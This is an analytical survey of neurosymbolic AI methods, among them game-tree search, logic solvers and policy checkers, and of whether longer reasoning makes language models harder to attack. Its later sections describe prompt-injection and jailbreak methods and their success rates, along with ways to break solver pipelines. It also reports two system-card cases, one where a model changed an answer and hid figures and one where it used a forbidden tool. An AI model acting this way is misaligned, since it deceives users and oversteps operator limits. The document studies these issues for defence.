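*PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025) puts a language model inside a tree search for Pokémon battles. Each player has a team of six creatures, with one active at a time, and each turn either attacks or switches to another creature. Players see only part of the opposing team, and by one estimate there are about 10³⁵⁴ possibilities on the first turn.

Minimax search chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. For a search one turn deep, the rule is

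chosen action = the a that maximises [ minimum over replies b of the expected value V after a and b ]

A deeper search repeats the maximum and minimum for each further turn. In PokéChamp, a language model suggests the actions to consider, predicts the opponent's likely replies, and supplies the value V where the search stops. The symbolic part estimates the opponent's hidden statistics from records of past games and uses a battle simulator to compute the result of each pair of actions.

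With GPT-4o, PokéChamp won 84% of its games against Abyssal, the strongest rule-based program in the tests, and 76% against PokéLLMon, an earlier agent that relies on prompting a language model. Other results suggest that combining a language model with search matters. Against Abyssal, PokéLLMon won 40% of its games, and a simple one-step search without a language model won 44%. The researchers report only that each pairing had at least 25 games. If there were exactly 25, PokéChamp's true win rate could be from 64% to 95% against Abyssal and from 55% to 91% against PokéLLMon. Both opponents were fixed programs that did not adapt to PokéChamp.

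The formula takes the minimum over only the replies the language model suggests, so the search is less cautious than it looks. In records of human games, the model's top prediction matched the opponent's actual move 13% to 16% of the time, depending on the players' skill, and its top five included that move 39% to 53% of the time. These figures overstate the problem because several moves may be equally good in a given position, but an opponent can still win with a reply the search never examined.

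PokéChamp also doesn't randomise. Karten and colleagues chose to look for a single safe action because of the time limits in live play. When neither player knows the other's next move, such an action may not exist, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The team then entered PokéChamp in an anonymous online league. It ran out of time in about a third of its games and won 76% of the rest. Leaving out the timeouts, the researchers projected a rating in the top 10% to 30% of players. It struggled against opponents who stalled or switched creatures very often, probably because it could look only a few turns ahead.

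At live demonstrations, people who knew they were facing PokéChamp worked out that it was weak against frequent switching and changed their play to exploit this. Karten and colleagues report no win rate for these games, so the evidence is informal, but it comes from opponents who were deliberately adapting to the system. The researchers concluded that accurate testing requires anonymity. This is sensible for measuring strength against ordinary players, but an anonymous league can't show how the program would do against someone who has studied it. Cicero's league results have the same limitation.

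### Generative Cut-the-Rope

Security contests test these methods in conditions closer to those with real adversaries. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) describe Generative Cut-the-Rope, which gives game-theoretic advice to a language-model agent that attacks or defends computer systems in exercises. Most of the team works at Alias Robotics, which develops the agent, and the team ran the tests itself.

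The system works in a cycle:

1. A language model reads the agent's log and extracts a graph. The points are parts of the system or stages of an attack, and the arrows show how an attacker could move between them.
2. A solver treats the graph as a zero-sum game and computes an equilibrium.
3. Either fixed templates or a language model turns the result into a short digest of advice.
4. The digest goes into the agent's instructions, and the cycle repeats after about every five of the agent's interactions, which amount to roughly 80 uses of its software tools.

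The underlying game, Cut-the-Rope, is older than this system. An attacker is already somewhere in the network and moves along a path towards a target. The defender doesn't know where the attacker is and can inspect one place at a time. The defender's best strategy is

σ* = the σ that minimises [ maximum over π and θ of ( 1 − U(σ, π, θ) ) ]

where σ gives the probability of inspecting each place, π is the attacker's path and θ is the attacker's starting point. U is the probability of catching the attacker, which is the sum over all places c of

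σ(c) × P(c | π, θ)

and P(c | π, θ) is the probability that the attacker is at c when the inspection happens. The formula therefore picks the inspection strategy that leaves the attacker the lowest chance of success, even if the attacker chooses the best path and starting point against it.

Suppose an attacker can take one of two paths. Inspecting place A catches an attacker on the first path half the time, and inspecting place B catches one on the second path a quarter of the time. A defender who always inspects A never catches anyone on the second path. The best strategy is to inspect A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time. The attacker then escapes with probability 5/6 on either path (1 − ⅓ × ½ on the first and 1 − ⅔ × ¼ on the second), so neither path is better.

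This guarantee holds only if the graph includes every path and the probabilities are right, and both are doubtful here. In five exercises, language models found 70% to 90% of the key points marked by human experts. If a missing point lies on a real path, the solver may leave that path undefended. The probabilities are even more doubtful. The original game uses estimates of how an attacker moves, but the new version replaces them with a score based on the number of messages, the amount of text and the computing cost in the agent's log. These quantities reflect how long the agent took, which may differ greatly from how hard the step would be for someone else. The paper also contradicts itself about whether a higher score means more effort or less.

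The equilibrium also serves only as advice in the agent's prompt. The agent can ignore it, so the symbolic part cannot override the network.

In the main test, the agent attempted one practice challenge 44 times, with a 40-minute limit per attempt. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for each success rate, calculated from the number of runs.

| Advice | Successes | Success rate | 95% range |
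|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 | 13.3% | 2% to 40% |
| Digest from fixed templates | 3 of 15 | 20.0% | 4% to 48% |
| Digest from a language model | 6 of 14 | 42.9% | 18% to 71% |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write in summary that the digest raised success from 20.0% to 42.9%, but those figures compare two kinds of digest. With no advice, the success rate was 13.3%. The gap between 13.3% and 42.9% is larger, but it rests on eight successes in total. If the advice made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one experiment in nine, by Fisher's exact test. For the gap between the two digests, the figure is about one in four.

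It is also unclear how much the equilibrium contributed. The template digest passed on the solver's results and led to only one more success than no advice. The gain was larger when a language model interpreted those results. A language model might have helped just as much by summarising the log without any game theory, but the experiment did not test this.

The researchers also ran contests in which each team had one attacking and one defending agent. All the agents used the same language model. The table shows how often teams with advice won and lost against teams without it in two contests, both rated "very easy". The other matches were draws.

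| Who received advice | Cowsay: won / lost | Pingpong: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker only | 33.3% / 42.9% | 19% / 23.8% |
| Defender only | 57.1% / 28.6% | 25% / 15% |
| Both, with separate graphs | 52.9% / 23.5% | 13.6% / 31.8% |
| Both, with one shared graph | 38.1% / 33.3% | 52.4% / 28.6% |

The developers emphasise that the shared graph won 52.4% of its matches and lost 28.6%. They report 25 matches per pairing, but those percentages don't give whole numbers of matches out of 25. They do fit 21 matches, with 11 wins, 6 losses and 4 draws. Two equally good teams would split 11 to 6 or wider about a third of the time. The shared graph won only narrowly in the other contest. Separate graphs did well in one contest and badly in the other, as often happens with small samples.

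When only the attacker received advice, it lost more matches than it won in both contests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that the attacker kept trying routes that no longer worked because the advice in its instructions outweighed new observations. With so few matches, the result could also be chance, but their explanation is plausible because an equilibrium computed from an old graph may be poor advice once the opponent has moved.

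All these opponents were copies of the same agent playing without advice, and none had trained against the system or studied its advice. An opponent who had might try to corrupt the agent's log. The log records material from the machines the agent examines, so someone who controls one of those machines could perhaps plant false clues there and distort the graph. The developers mention exercises against the best human attackers as future work.

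## Does a logic engine keep a language model's reasoning correct when the input is altered?

A logic engine keeps the deductions correct, but it works from whatever translation of the problem the language model gives it. In tests, swapping the nouns in a problem barely changed the accuracy of systems that combine the two. Adding irrelevant sentences lowered their accuracy more than it did for language models reasoning in ordinary words, and the combined systems were often less accurate to begin with. The tests described here all measured variation, and none had an adversary searching for the most damaging alteration.

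### From a question to a proof

The usual pipeline goes back to two systems from 2023, which Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, and Olausson, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *LINC*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the problem and translates the premises and the proposed conclusion into formulas. Its prompt contains a few worked examples.
2. A solver looks for a proof. For first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some", both systems use the theorem prover Prover9. The answer is True if the conclusion follows from the premises, False if its opposite follows, and Uncertain if neither does.
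3. If the solver cannot read the formulas, Logic-LM sends the error message back to the model, which tries again. LINC instead requests ten translations at the start, discards the unreadable ones and takes a majority vote among the remaining answers.

The pipeline helps most when a proof needs many steps. On ProofWriter, a set of machine-generated problems, LINC with GPT-4 scored 98.3%, about 26 points more than GPT-4 reasoning step by step in English. FOLIO's problems are harder to translate because experts wrote them in natural language, and LINC scored 72.5% on them, compared with 75.3% for step-by-step reasoning, a difference small enough to be chance. Logic-LM scored 78.9% on FOLIO, compared with 70.6% for step-by-step reasoning, but it used the language model's own step-by-step answer when its solver could not run a translation.

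As with game descriptions, a translation can run without an error and still be wrong. Repair fixes a translation's grammar more reliably than its meaning. On FOLIO, it raised the share of GPT-4's translations that the solver could run from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy on the translations that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%.

### A valid proof of the wrong conclusion

Suppose a company's rules and records contain these sentences: "Staff may open any report except a confidential one. Dana is on the staff. Report 7 is confidential." The question is whether Dana may open Report 7. A correct translation is

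for every person x and report r: staff(x) ∧ ¬confidential(r) → may_open(x, r)

for every person x and report r: staff(x) ∧ confidential(r) → ¬may_open(x, r)

staff(dana)

confidential(report7)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". From the second rule and the two facts, the engine derives ¬may_open(dana, report7), so Dana is not allowed to open the report.

Now suppose the language model drops the exception and replaces the two rules with one:

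for every person x and report r: staff(x) → may_open(x, r)

The engine derives may_open(dana, report7), which means that Dana may open the report. The engine still has the fact that Report 7 is confidential, but no rule uses that fact. The proof is valid and the engine is sound. The formulas run without an error, so the repair step never starts.

LINC's vote helps only if the mistake is uncommon. If three of the ten translations drop the exception, the other seven outvote them, but if seven drop it, the vote returns the wrong answer. An attacker who can influence the wording would therefore look for a phrasing that the model usually mistranslates.

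Other translation errors leave the engine unable to prove anything. If the model records the fact as confidential_report(report7) while the rules use confidential(r), the engine treats them as unrelated and returns Uncertain. Olausson and colleagues found several such errors, including one in which GPT-4 translated "Harry read the book" without recording that Harry is a person, so a rule about people who read books did not apply to him. They report that LINC found fewer of the true and false conclusions than step-by-step reasoning, but was right more often when it gave a definite answer. A system that refuses whenever the answer is Uncertain could tolerate the missing proofs, but it would refuse many legitimate requests.

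### Swapping the nouns

A language model may answer a logic problem correctly because the conclusion is familiar, without following the argument. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) tested whether a solver removes this weakness. They used 81 "counterfactual" FOLIO problems, in which earlier researchers had replaced key nouns with implausible ones without changing the logic or the correct answers. For example, "all dogs are mammals" might become "all dogs are teapots".

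They ran LINC with Prover9 and five open language models, and compared it with the same models answering directly or reasoning step by step. They also tried NSCoT, a combination in which the model briefly explains each sentence before translating it. Every method took a majority vote over ten attempts. Each cell gives accuracy on the original problems, then on the altered ones.

| Language model | Direct answer | Step by step | LINC | NSCoT |
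|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3, 7B | 85% → 44% | 88% → 62% | 60% → 57% | 54% → 49% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 84% → 65% | 88% → 86% | 67% → 67% | 63% → 63% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 86% → 48% | 93% → 73% | 60% → 56% | 60% → 59% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 90% → 73% | 93% → 90% | 69% → 67% | 67% → 63% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 93% → 81% | 89% → 90% | 70% → 74% | 75% → 74% |

When the input was altered, LINC's accuracy never fell by more than five percentage points, whereas the accuracy of direct answers fell by 11 to 41. This makes sense because "mammal" and "teapot" are both just labels to Prover9, LINC's logic engine. Five points is only about four of the 81 problems, so the test could have missed a small real effect.

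Even so, step-by-step reasoning beat LINC on the altered problems with all five models. Its average accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, while LINC's went from 65% to 64%. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "Uncertain" never changes its answer.

Most of LINC's lost accuracy came from inconsistent translations. A model might use the labels Dog and CuteDog without stating that a cute dog is a dog, and Prover9 then can't connect them. It might also write Likes(x, y) in one formula and Likes(x) in another, which Prover9 rejects. In preliminary tests, sending the error messages back to the model for up to three more attempts made more translations run but lowered accuracy.

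NSCoT's written explanations helped on the full FOLIO validation set of 204 unaltered problems, where its accuracy averaged 65% across the five models, compared with 59% for LINC and 70% for step-by-step reasoning. On the smaller set of 81 problems, NSCoT was as stable as LINC but no more accurate overall. Bansal and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how the earlier researchers selected those 81 problems.

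### Adding irrelevant sentences

Changing the words in a sentence leaves its structure intact, so the translation can stay almost the same. Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, made translation harder by putting one, two or four irrelevant sentences before each problem, without changing the correct answer. Some were facts from Wikipedia, such as the distance between two towns. Others were logical statements like "All dresses are clothes", or truisms like "True is not false".

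One study tested GPT-4o-mini and six open models on 520 short problems. Without noise, the solver pipeline and plain reasoning performed about equally. With noise, plain reasoning stayed at an average accuracy of 73% to 74%, but the pipeline fell by 4% to 11%. Added Wikipedia sentences did little harm because the models mostly left them out of the translation. But the models tried to translate added logical statements and truisms, and often produced formulas the solver could not read. Adding more logical statements lowered accuracy further.

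Many of these failures occurred because the solver could not read the model's translation, not because it produced a wrong proof. The three weakest models produced readable logic for 4% to 37% of the noisy problems, and Hoppe and colleagues used random guesses as the answers to the rest. When a translation ran, the pipeline was more accurate than plain reasoning for most kinds of noise. The problems whose translations ran may have been easier, but the result supports the researchers' suggestion to fall back on plain reasoning when the solver fails.

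An attacker might be able to exploit that fallback. Truisms often broke the translation because the models wrote symbols for "true" and "false" that the logic language did not define. Inserting one such line into a document might make the solver reject the whole translation, and the language model would then answer without the logic engine. Although Hoppe and colleagues call their noise adversarial, they drew the sentences at random, so their figures are averages over that noise and do not measure the worst an attacker could do.

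The same study tested a harder change, also called counterfactual, which added a "not" to a premise and flipped the correct answer. For example, "men are mortal" became "men are immortal". Both the pipeline and plain reasoning lost 12% to 13% on average. The number of unreadable translations did not rise, which suggests the models wrote well-formed formulas that handled the new "not" incorrectly. This doesn't contradict Bansal and colleagues' result, since a swapped noun can be copied directly into the translation, but a negation has to be put in the right place.

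Error messages did not solve either problem. They reduced the number of unreadable formulas under noise but did not consistently improve accuracy, even when the researchers added warnings about suspicious constructions, such as a question that used a term missing from the premises.

### Rules that yield to exceptions

Laws, contracts and medical guidelines often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions somewhere else. First-order logic handles this awkwardly, because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. If the engine has the rule that staff may open every report, adding the fact that Report 7 is confidential won't remove the conclusion that staff may open it. The translator therefore has to find every exception and build it into the rule.

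Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, use an engine called ErgoAI that supports defeasible rules, meaning rules that others can override. The translator can then keep the structure of the original text:

rule A: staff may open reports

rule B: staff may not open confidential reports

rule B overrides rule A

Given only the fact that Dana is on the staff, the engine derives that she may open Report 7. When the fact that the report is confidential is added, the engine applies rule B and withdraws that conclusion.

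LOGicalThought first has a language model select the relevant guidelines and list the concepts, facts and questions they contain. The model turns this list into an ErgoAI program. A script corrects common syntax errors, and the system deletes any facts or rules that still don't compile. The ErgoAI engine runs the questions against the remaining program. The language model then receives the list, this program and the engine's answers, and decides whether a statement follows from the guidelines, contradicts them or does neither.

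The researchers tested it on contracts, US tax law, clinical trial reports and the rules of Dungeons & Dragons. They report an overall improvement of 11.84% across the language models. Compared with the strongest alternative, the gains were up to 13.2% on conditional statements and 10.2% on negation, but only 5.5% on exceptions, which they chose ErgoAI to handle. They generated the test statements from templates and checked a sample of 100 from each set by hand, so the results cover varied wording but not attempts to mislead the system.

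Deleting rules that fail to compile could be dangerous in a security setting. If rule B contains a syntax error and rule A does not, the remaining program lets Dana open every report. The developers acknowledge that deletion can remove important information. The language model might still account for the exception in its list, but because it also makes the final decision, it can override ErgoAI's answer even when the program is correct.

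### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work at Amazon, describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues released an earlier version of the paper in November 2025.

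The company first uploads its policy. The tool splits the document into passages, and a language model translates each into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard logic language. The tool sends any syntax errors back to the model for repair. It then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and combines all the rules into a policy model. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules. Experts can inspect the rules in structured English, run test questions and correct mistakes, but this step is optional.

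When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises P and a conclusion C. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes a premise about money and a conclusion about entry. A solver compares the translations by meaning, so differently written formulas can still agree:

confidence in (P, C) = share of translations that imply "if P, then C" without contradicting P

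If two models translate the answer as "entry allowed" and the third as "entry not allowed", the two versions get confidence scores of 2/3 and 1/3. The default setting requires all three to agree, so the tool reports the translation as ambiguous. If they agree, the solver checks the claim C against the policy model M. The answer is valid if C follows from M and P, and invalid if the opposite of C follows. If neither follows, the tool gives one scenario where the answer is true and one where it is false.

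In one example, the solver caught a chatbot's error that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted. A park charges $50, with discounts for the low season and for older visitors, and sells credits, at less than face value, that cover part of the admission. The chatbot tells an older visitor that $35.40 is not enough in the low season. The total is $35.75 without credits, but the solver found that buying $15 of credits for $9 lowers it to just under $35.34, even though using credits reduces the discount.

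### What the 99% figure measures

An and colleagues report soundness above 99%. They use the word differently from logicians, for whom soundness is a property of the engine. Their formula is

soundness = 1 − (answers wrongly approved ÷ all answers checked)

Researchers tested the tool on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, checking each pair three times. Some pairs were correct, and others had conditions removed, negated or contradicted. The tool wrongly approved an answer in 10 of the 1,689 checks, so 99.4% of checks were free of this error. That figure means little on its own, because a tool that rejected every answer would score 100%. This tool approved 14.9% of the correct answers.

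The table reports the two numbers separately. The correct verdict was rejection for 558 of the answers and approval for 1,131. The language-model judges read the policy and the answer and gave a verdict without using a solver.

| Method | Wrongly approved | Correctly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agreeing | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (14.9%) |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28.0%) |
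| Language-model judge, three verdicts agreeing | 30 (5.4%) | 366 (32.4%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 49 (8.8%) | 622 (55.0%) |
| LINC | 1 (0.2%) | 75 (6.6%) |
| Logic-LM | 33 (5.9%) | 210 (18.6%) |

When it used only one translation, Amazon's tool performed much like the three agreeing judges, so much of its advantage seems to come from comparing translations. That comparison also made it lose almost half of its correct approvals. LINC approved the fewest bad answers, largely because it approved so few answers overall. It failed to produce a verdict 696 times.

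An attacker who submits only bad answers would have a 1.8% chance of getting each one through. If reworded attempts were independent, 39 of them would be slightly more likely than not to produce a success. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and an attacker who learned which phrasings all three translators get wrong might need far fewer. An and colleagues did not test this. Their examples came from mechanical edits, which they say may not represent the mistakes chatbots make.

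They tested what happens when a language model revises rejected answers using the tool's feedback, which is the closest their paper comes to testing an attack on the checker. After up to ten revisions, the share of approved answers rose from 10.5% to 23.6%. The three-verdict judge disagreed with roughly two in five of the final approvals, but it also rejects most correct answers, so many of the disputed approvals may have been right. Human labels are better evidence, but they covered only 14 questions, none of which could be answered from the documents. After revisions, the tool approved an answer to one of these questions. The three-verdict judge approved answers to nine when the revisions used its own feedback instead. The revising model was trying to give correct answers, but an attacker could use the same feedback to get a false answer approved.

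### What nobody has verified

Nobody has proved that the policy model matches the document, and three language models can all make the same mistake when translating an answer.

An airline's refund policy says that passengers who did not travel get no refund if the flight operated, then lists exceptions in a later section. The tool translated both parts into rules without connecting them, so for a passenger denied boarding, one rule gave a refund and another refused it. The solver detected the contradiction and identified the rules responsible. If the translation had left out the exception, as in Dana's case, the solver would have had no contradiction to detect.

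Human review fixed many such errors. With the original translation of the airline's policy, the tool approved 2 of 18 bad answers and 11 of 44 good ones. After several hours of expert corrections, it approved none of the bad answers and 20 of the good ones. The reviewers had used some of the test questions while making corrections, and only about a third were new to them, so the improvement may be smaller on other questions.

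*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, proposes an automatic check and tests it on two Texas legal codes. A language model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and a solver checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. A mismatch shows that at least one of the translations was wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both versions can share an error. If the first translation of Dana's rule drops the exception, a faithful translation back into English gives "Staff may open any report", which then translates into the same faulty formula.

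Software verification has the same problem. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents translate a program and its intended behaviour into a formal language, then search for a proof that a verifier can check. Because nobody has formally confirmed all the translations, the paper calls the result "formal program reasoning" and warns against treating it as end-to-end verification of the original program.

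### Do stronger models still need the solver?

The early results suggest that a solver adds less as language models improve. On FOLIO, LINC beat step-by-step reasoning by 14 points with StarCoder+, a small open model, and by 8 points with GPT-3.5, but trailed it by 3 points with GPT-4. Stronger models were also more stable without a solver. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, swapping the nouns lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by 19 points and the larger model's by 11 when the models answered directly. When the larger model reasoned step by step, its score did not fall.

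Better models should also translate problems into formal logic more accurately. In the LINC experiments, 38% of StarCoder+'s translations had syntax errors, compared with 13% of GPT-4's. Since better models improve results both with and without a logic engine, we need direct tests to tell whether the gap is closing, and none of these experiments includes the strongest models of 2026.

A study from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives some reason to keep the solver. CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”* describes how Aditya Thimmaiah and colleagues gave 11 models formal rules that conflicted with their training. Some programs used "+" for subtraction and "−" for addition. Others replaced the usual operators with unfamiliar letters from the Caucasian Albanian script. The models had to predict each program's final state,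 which rules it would use, and what steps it would take.

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro did well across all three tasks, and it failed when the programs had nested loops and other complex structure. Google released that model in 2025, so newer ones may do better. The rules in this test were already formal, so the weakest step in the pipeline, translation, wasn't needed. An ordinary interpreter that implemented the rules would run the programs correctly, because it hasn't been trained on another meaning of "+".

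## Does longer step-by-step reasoning make a language model harder to attack?

Longer reasoning often helps a language model follow a clear rule under attack, but it helps much less when the rule is vague. In 2026 tests of leading models, reasoning reduced successful attacks in some settings and increased them in others, and the choice of model usually mattered more than reasoning did. These models had no symbolic engine, so their results are the baseline for judging neural-symbolic hybrids.

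### Reasoning without an engine

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's safety tests, says the company trains its models to do this through reinforcement learning, which teaches them to try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Developers can also vary how long a trained model reasons. The computation it uses while answering is called inference-time compute.

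A language model generates a chain of thought like any other text, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, even when it looks like a logical derivation. A logic engine adds mammal(rex) only if its rules and stored facts imply it, but nothing guarantees that each step in a chain of thought follows from the last, or that the answer follows from the steps.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case in which the model, working on a multiple-choice question, subtracted 2,400 from 5,700 and correctly got 3,300. That wasn't one of the options, so the model answered 3,600 and left out the figures that would have exposed the mismatch. In another case, the model had instructions not to use command-line tools to fetch web pages. In its reasoning, it called the instruction "unambiguous", then argued that it didn't apply, and it used such a tool anyway. Anthropic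 found each type of behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Neither case involved an attacker, but an attacker could try to produce the same kind of failure.

### OpenAI's experiments with more reasoning

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. They requested different amounts of reasoning and measured how often attacks succeeded. They did not train the models against these attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect. For images, they used a version of o1 that accepts pictures.

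| Task | Attacker's aim | Effect of more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and mathematics | A particular wrong answer | Attack success fell towards zero |
| Answering a question from a web page | A particular word instead of the answer | Attack success fell to zero in most settings |
| Harmful requests with known attacks | Prohibited help | Resistance rose almost steadily |
| Harmful requests reworded by an attacker | Prohibited help | Little evidence of improvement |
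| Identifying objects in difficult or altered images | A wrong label | Accuracy generally rose |

In the mathematics tasks, the model had instructions to ignore a marked block of text, and the attacker controlled the block's contents. Some attacks were fixed in advance. Others were adaptive, with a second language model revising the attack up to 25 times based on why earlier attempts had failed. Both kinds became less successful as the target model reasoned longer.

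More reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. When the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at the lowest levels of reasoning, probably because the model couldn't carry out the instruction. The attack succeeded more often with a little more reasoning, then its success rate fell towards zero.

Another adaptive attack used direct access to the model's internal workings, which ordinary users don't have. More reasoning helped on nearly every task, but an attacker with few limits on what it could change still succeeded almost every time.

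Reworded harmful requests still succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguity than to a failure of robustness. Once an attacker removed the signs of harmful intent, the request often had legitimate uses. Answering it might not break OpenAI's policy, even though the automatic grader counted the answer as a success for the attacker.

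They compare the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law, but it doesn't fill gaps in the law. Hybrids have a similar problem when their specifications are incomplete. An engine that checks only a £500 limit can't notice that ten £499 invoices look suspicious. A language model might, but these results give little reason to rely on it to do so.

The team also had 40 people try to obtain prohibited content from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. A successful attack took an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level, between 15.6 and 16.8 at the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the team tried the successful attacks at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Attackers therefore needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, but they could still succeed.

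At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often when the model's reasoning was among the longest 5% than when it was of typical length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that models can get trapped in unproductive loops, which an attacker might induce. But difficult cases could both lengthen the reasoning and favour the attacker, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra length caused the failures.

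An attacker can also try to make the model reason less. This worked better against o1-mini than o1-preview. Operators could guard against this attack by watching for unusually short reasoning.

### What happens when attackers can see the reasoning

Six months later, Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated this kind of test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, 2025). They set reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its limit, they cut off the reasoning and asked for an answer, and if it stopped early, they prompted it to continue.

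One of their tests measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or email, to divert it from its user's request. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. In another test, the rate at which the model protected a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. Resistance to harmful requests barely changed.

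Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement against prompt injection mainly to an explicit warning in the prompt, which longer reasoning helped the models follow. They used simple attacks, none designed to target the reasoning, so these figures don't measure worst-case robustness.

The figures also count only the final answer. When the researchers checked the reasoning itself for unsafe material, the trend reversed. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of prompt-injection tests with clean reasoning fell from about 90% at 100 reasoning tokens to below 20% at 16,000.

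How much unsafe reasoning matters depends on what the attacker wants. If a secret or dangerous information appears in visible reasoning, it has leaked even if the final answer withholds it. In prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the final output, so Wu and colleagues consider unsafe reasoning less of a practical concern there.

### Why more steps can add risk

The researchers explain the reversal with a simple probability argument. If every token has at least a probability p of being unsafe, whatever came before it, then for a chain of L tokens

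probability of at least one unsafe token ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

Suppose p is exactly one in 10,000. The probability is about 1% for 100 tokens, 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000.

The argument depends on the risk at each step never falling below p. Once a model has recognised an attack, the risk at later steps might be much lower. A later step can also correct an earlier one, so longer reasoning can make the final answer safer while making a mistake along the way more likely. A sound logic engine makes no such mistakes in its deductions.

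Correction may come too late if the model can use software tools while it reasons, because an unsafe step may already have sent a message or deleted a file. Wu and colleagues tested this with simulated tools. Phi-4-reason resisted 100% of attacks with a budget of 100 tokens, but about 87% with 8,000. Hiding the reasoning would not prevent such failures. The evidence is preliminary because the models had no built-in ability to use tools, and a 100-token budget leaves little room to call one.

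Hidden reasoning can also leak. Wu and colleagues cite a competition in which people exposed the hidden reasoning of o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

### Why some models benefit more than others

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that inference-time compute improves robustness more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, extra compute consistently helped more in models that were already more robust, and model size did not explain this. A developer could therefore gain more robustness from longer reasoning by first training the model on attacks.

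If this is right, reasoning helps least against attacks unlike anything in training, which are the ones an adaptive attacker would look for. Similarly, extra search protected KataGo less when its network evaluated the position incorrectly.

### Prompt injection in 2026

Anthropic tested several models with and without extended thinking, its name for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the percentage of prompt-injection attempts that succeeded without additional safeguards, so lower is better. In the computer-use tests, the model operated a graphical interface.

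| Model | Thinking | Coding | Computer use | Web browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44% | 6.21% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | On | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.29% | 6.04% | 1.01% |
| Claude Opus 5 | On | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 0.41% | 0.39% | 4.30% |

Thinking lowered the attack success rate in four of the nine comparisons and raised it in five, though several differences are too small to mean much. With Opus 4.8, it more than halved successful attacks in coding but nearly doubled them in the browser. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 reduced the attack success rate in every setting, usually by far more than turning thinking on or off did.

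General ability doesn't explain the differences either. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers more capable overall than Opus 5, failed 29.7% of browser attempts with thinking on.

Anthropic describes all three tests as adaptive, but the attacks were developed in different ways. In computer use, an automated attacker optimised its attacks directly on the test scenarios. In coding, Anthropic used an attacker that had trained on the same scenarios against earlier models, so it could have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 5. Professional testers wrote the browser attacks. A public contest in which people attack Opus 5 directly was still in preparation when Anthropic published the results in July 2026.

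A low average success rate can hide a serious weakness. In computer use, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With thinking on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, all in one scenario. An attacker who found that scenario would succeed about once in 13 attempts. In coding, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded, but the successes were spread across 13 of the 40 scenarios.

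Repeated attempts also helped attackers against earlier models. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, working in a graphical interface with extended thinking, succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6%.

### Comparing developers

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, worked with government institutes and AI developers to build a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. Contest participants wrote the attacks, and the organisers kept 1,130 that worked well across different models. This makes it a demanding test, but the attacks cannot adapt to a new model. With thinking on, the probability that at least one attack succeeded in 15 attempts was 2.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models had no extra safeguards, but the others might have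 had some.

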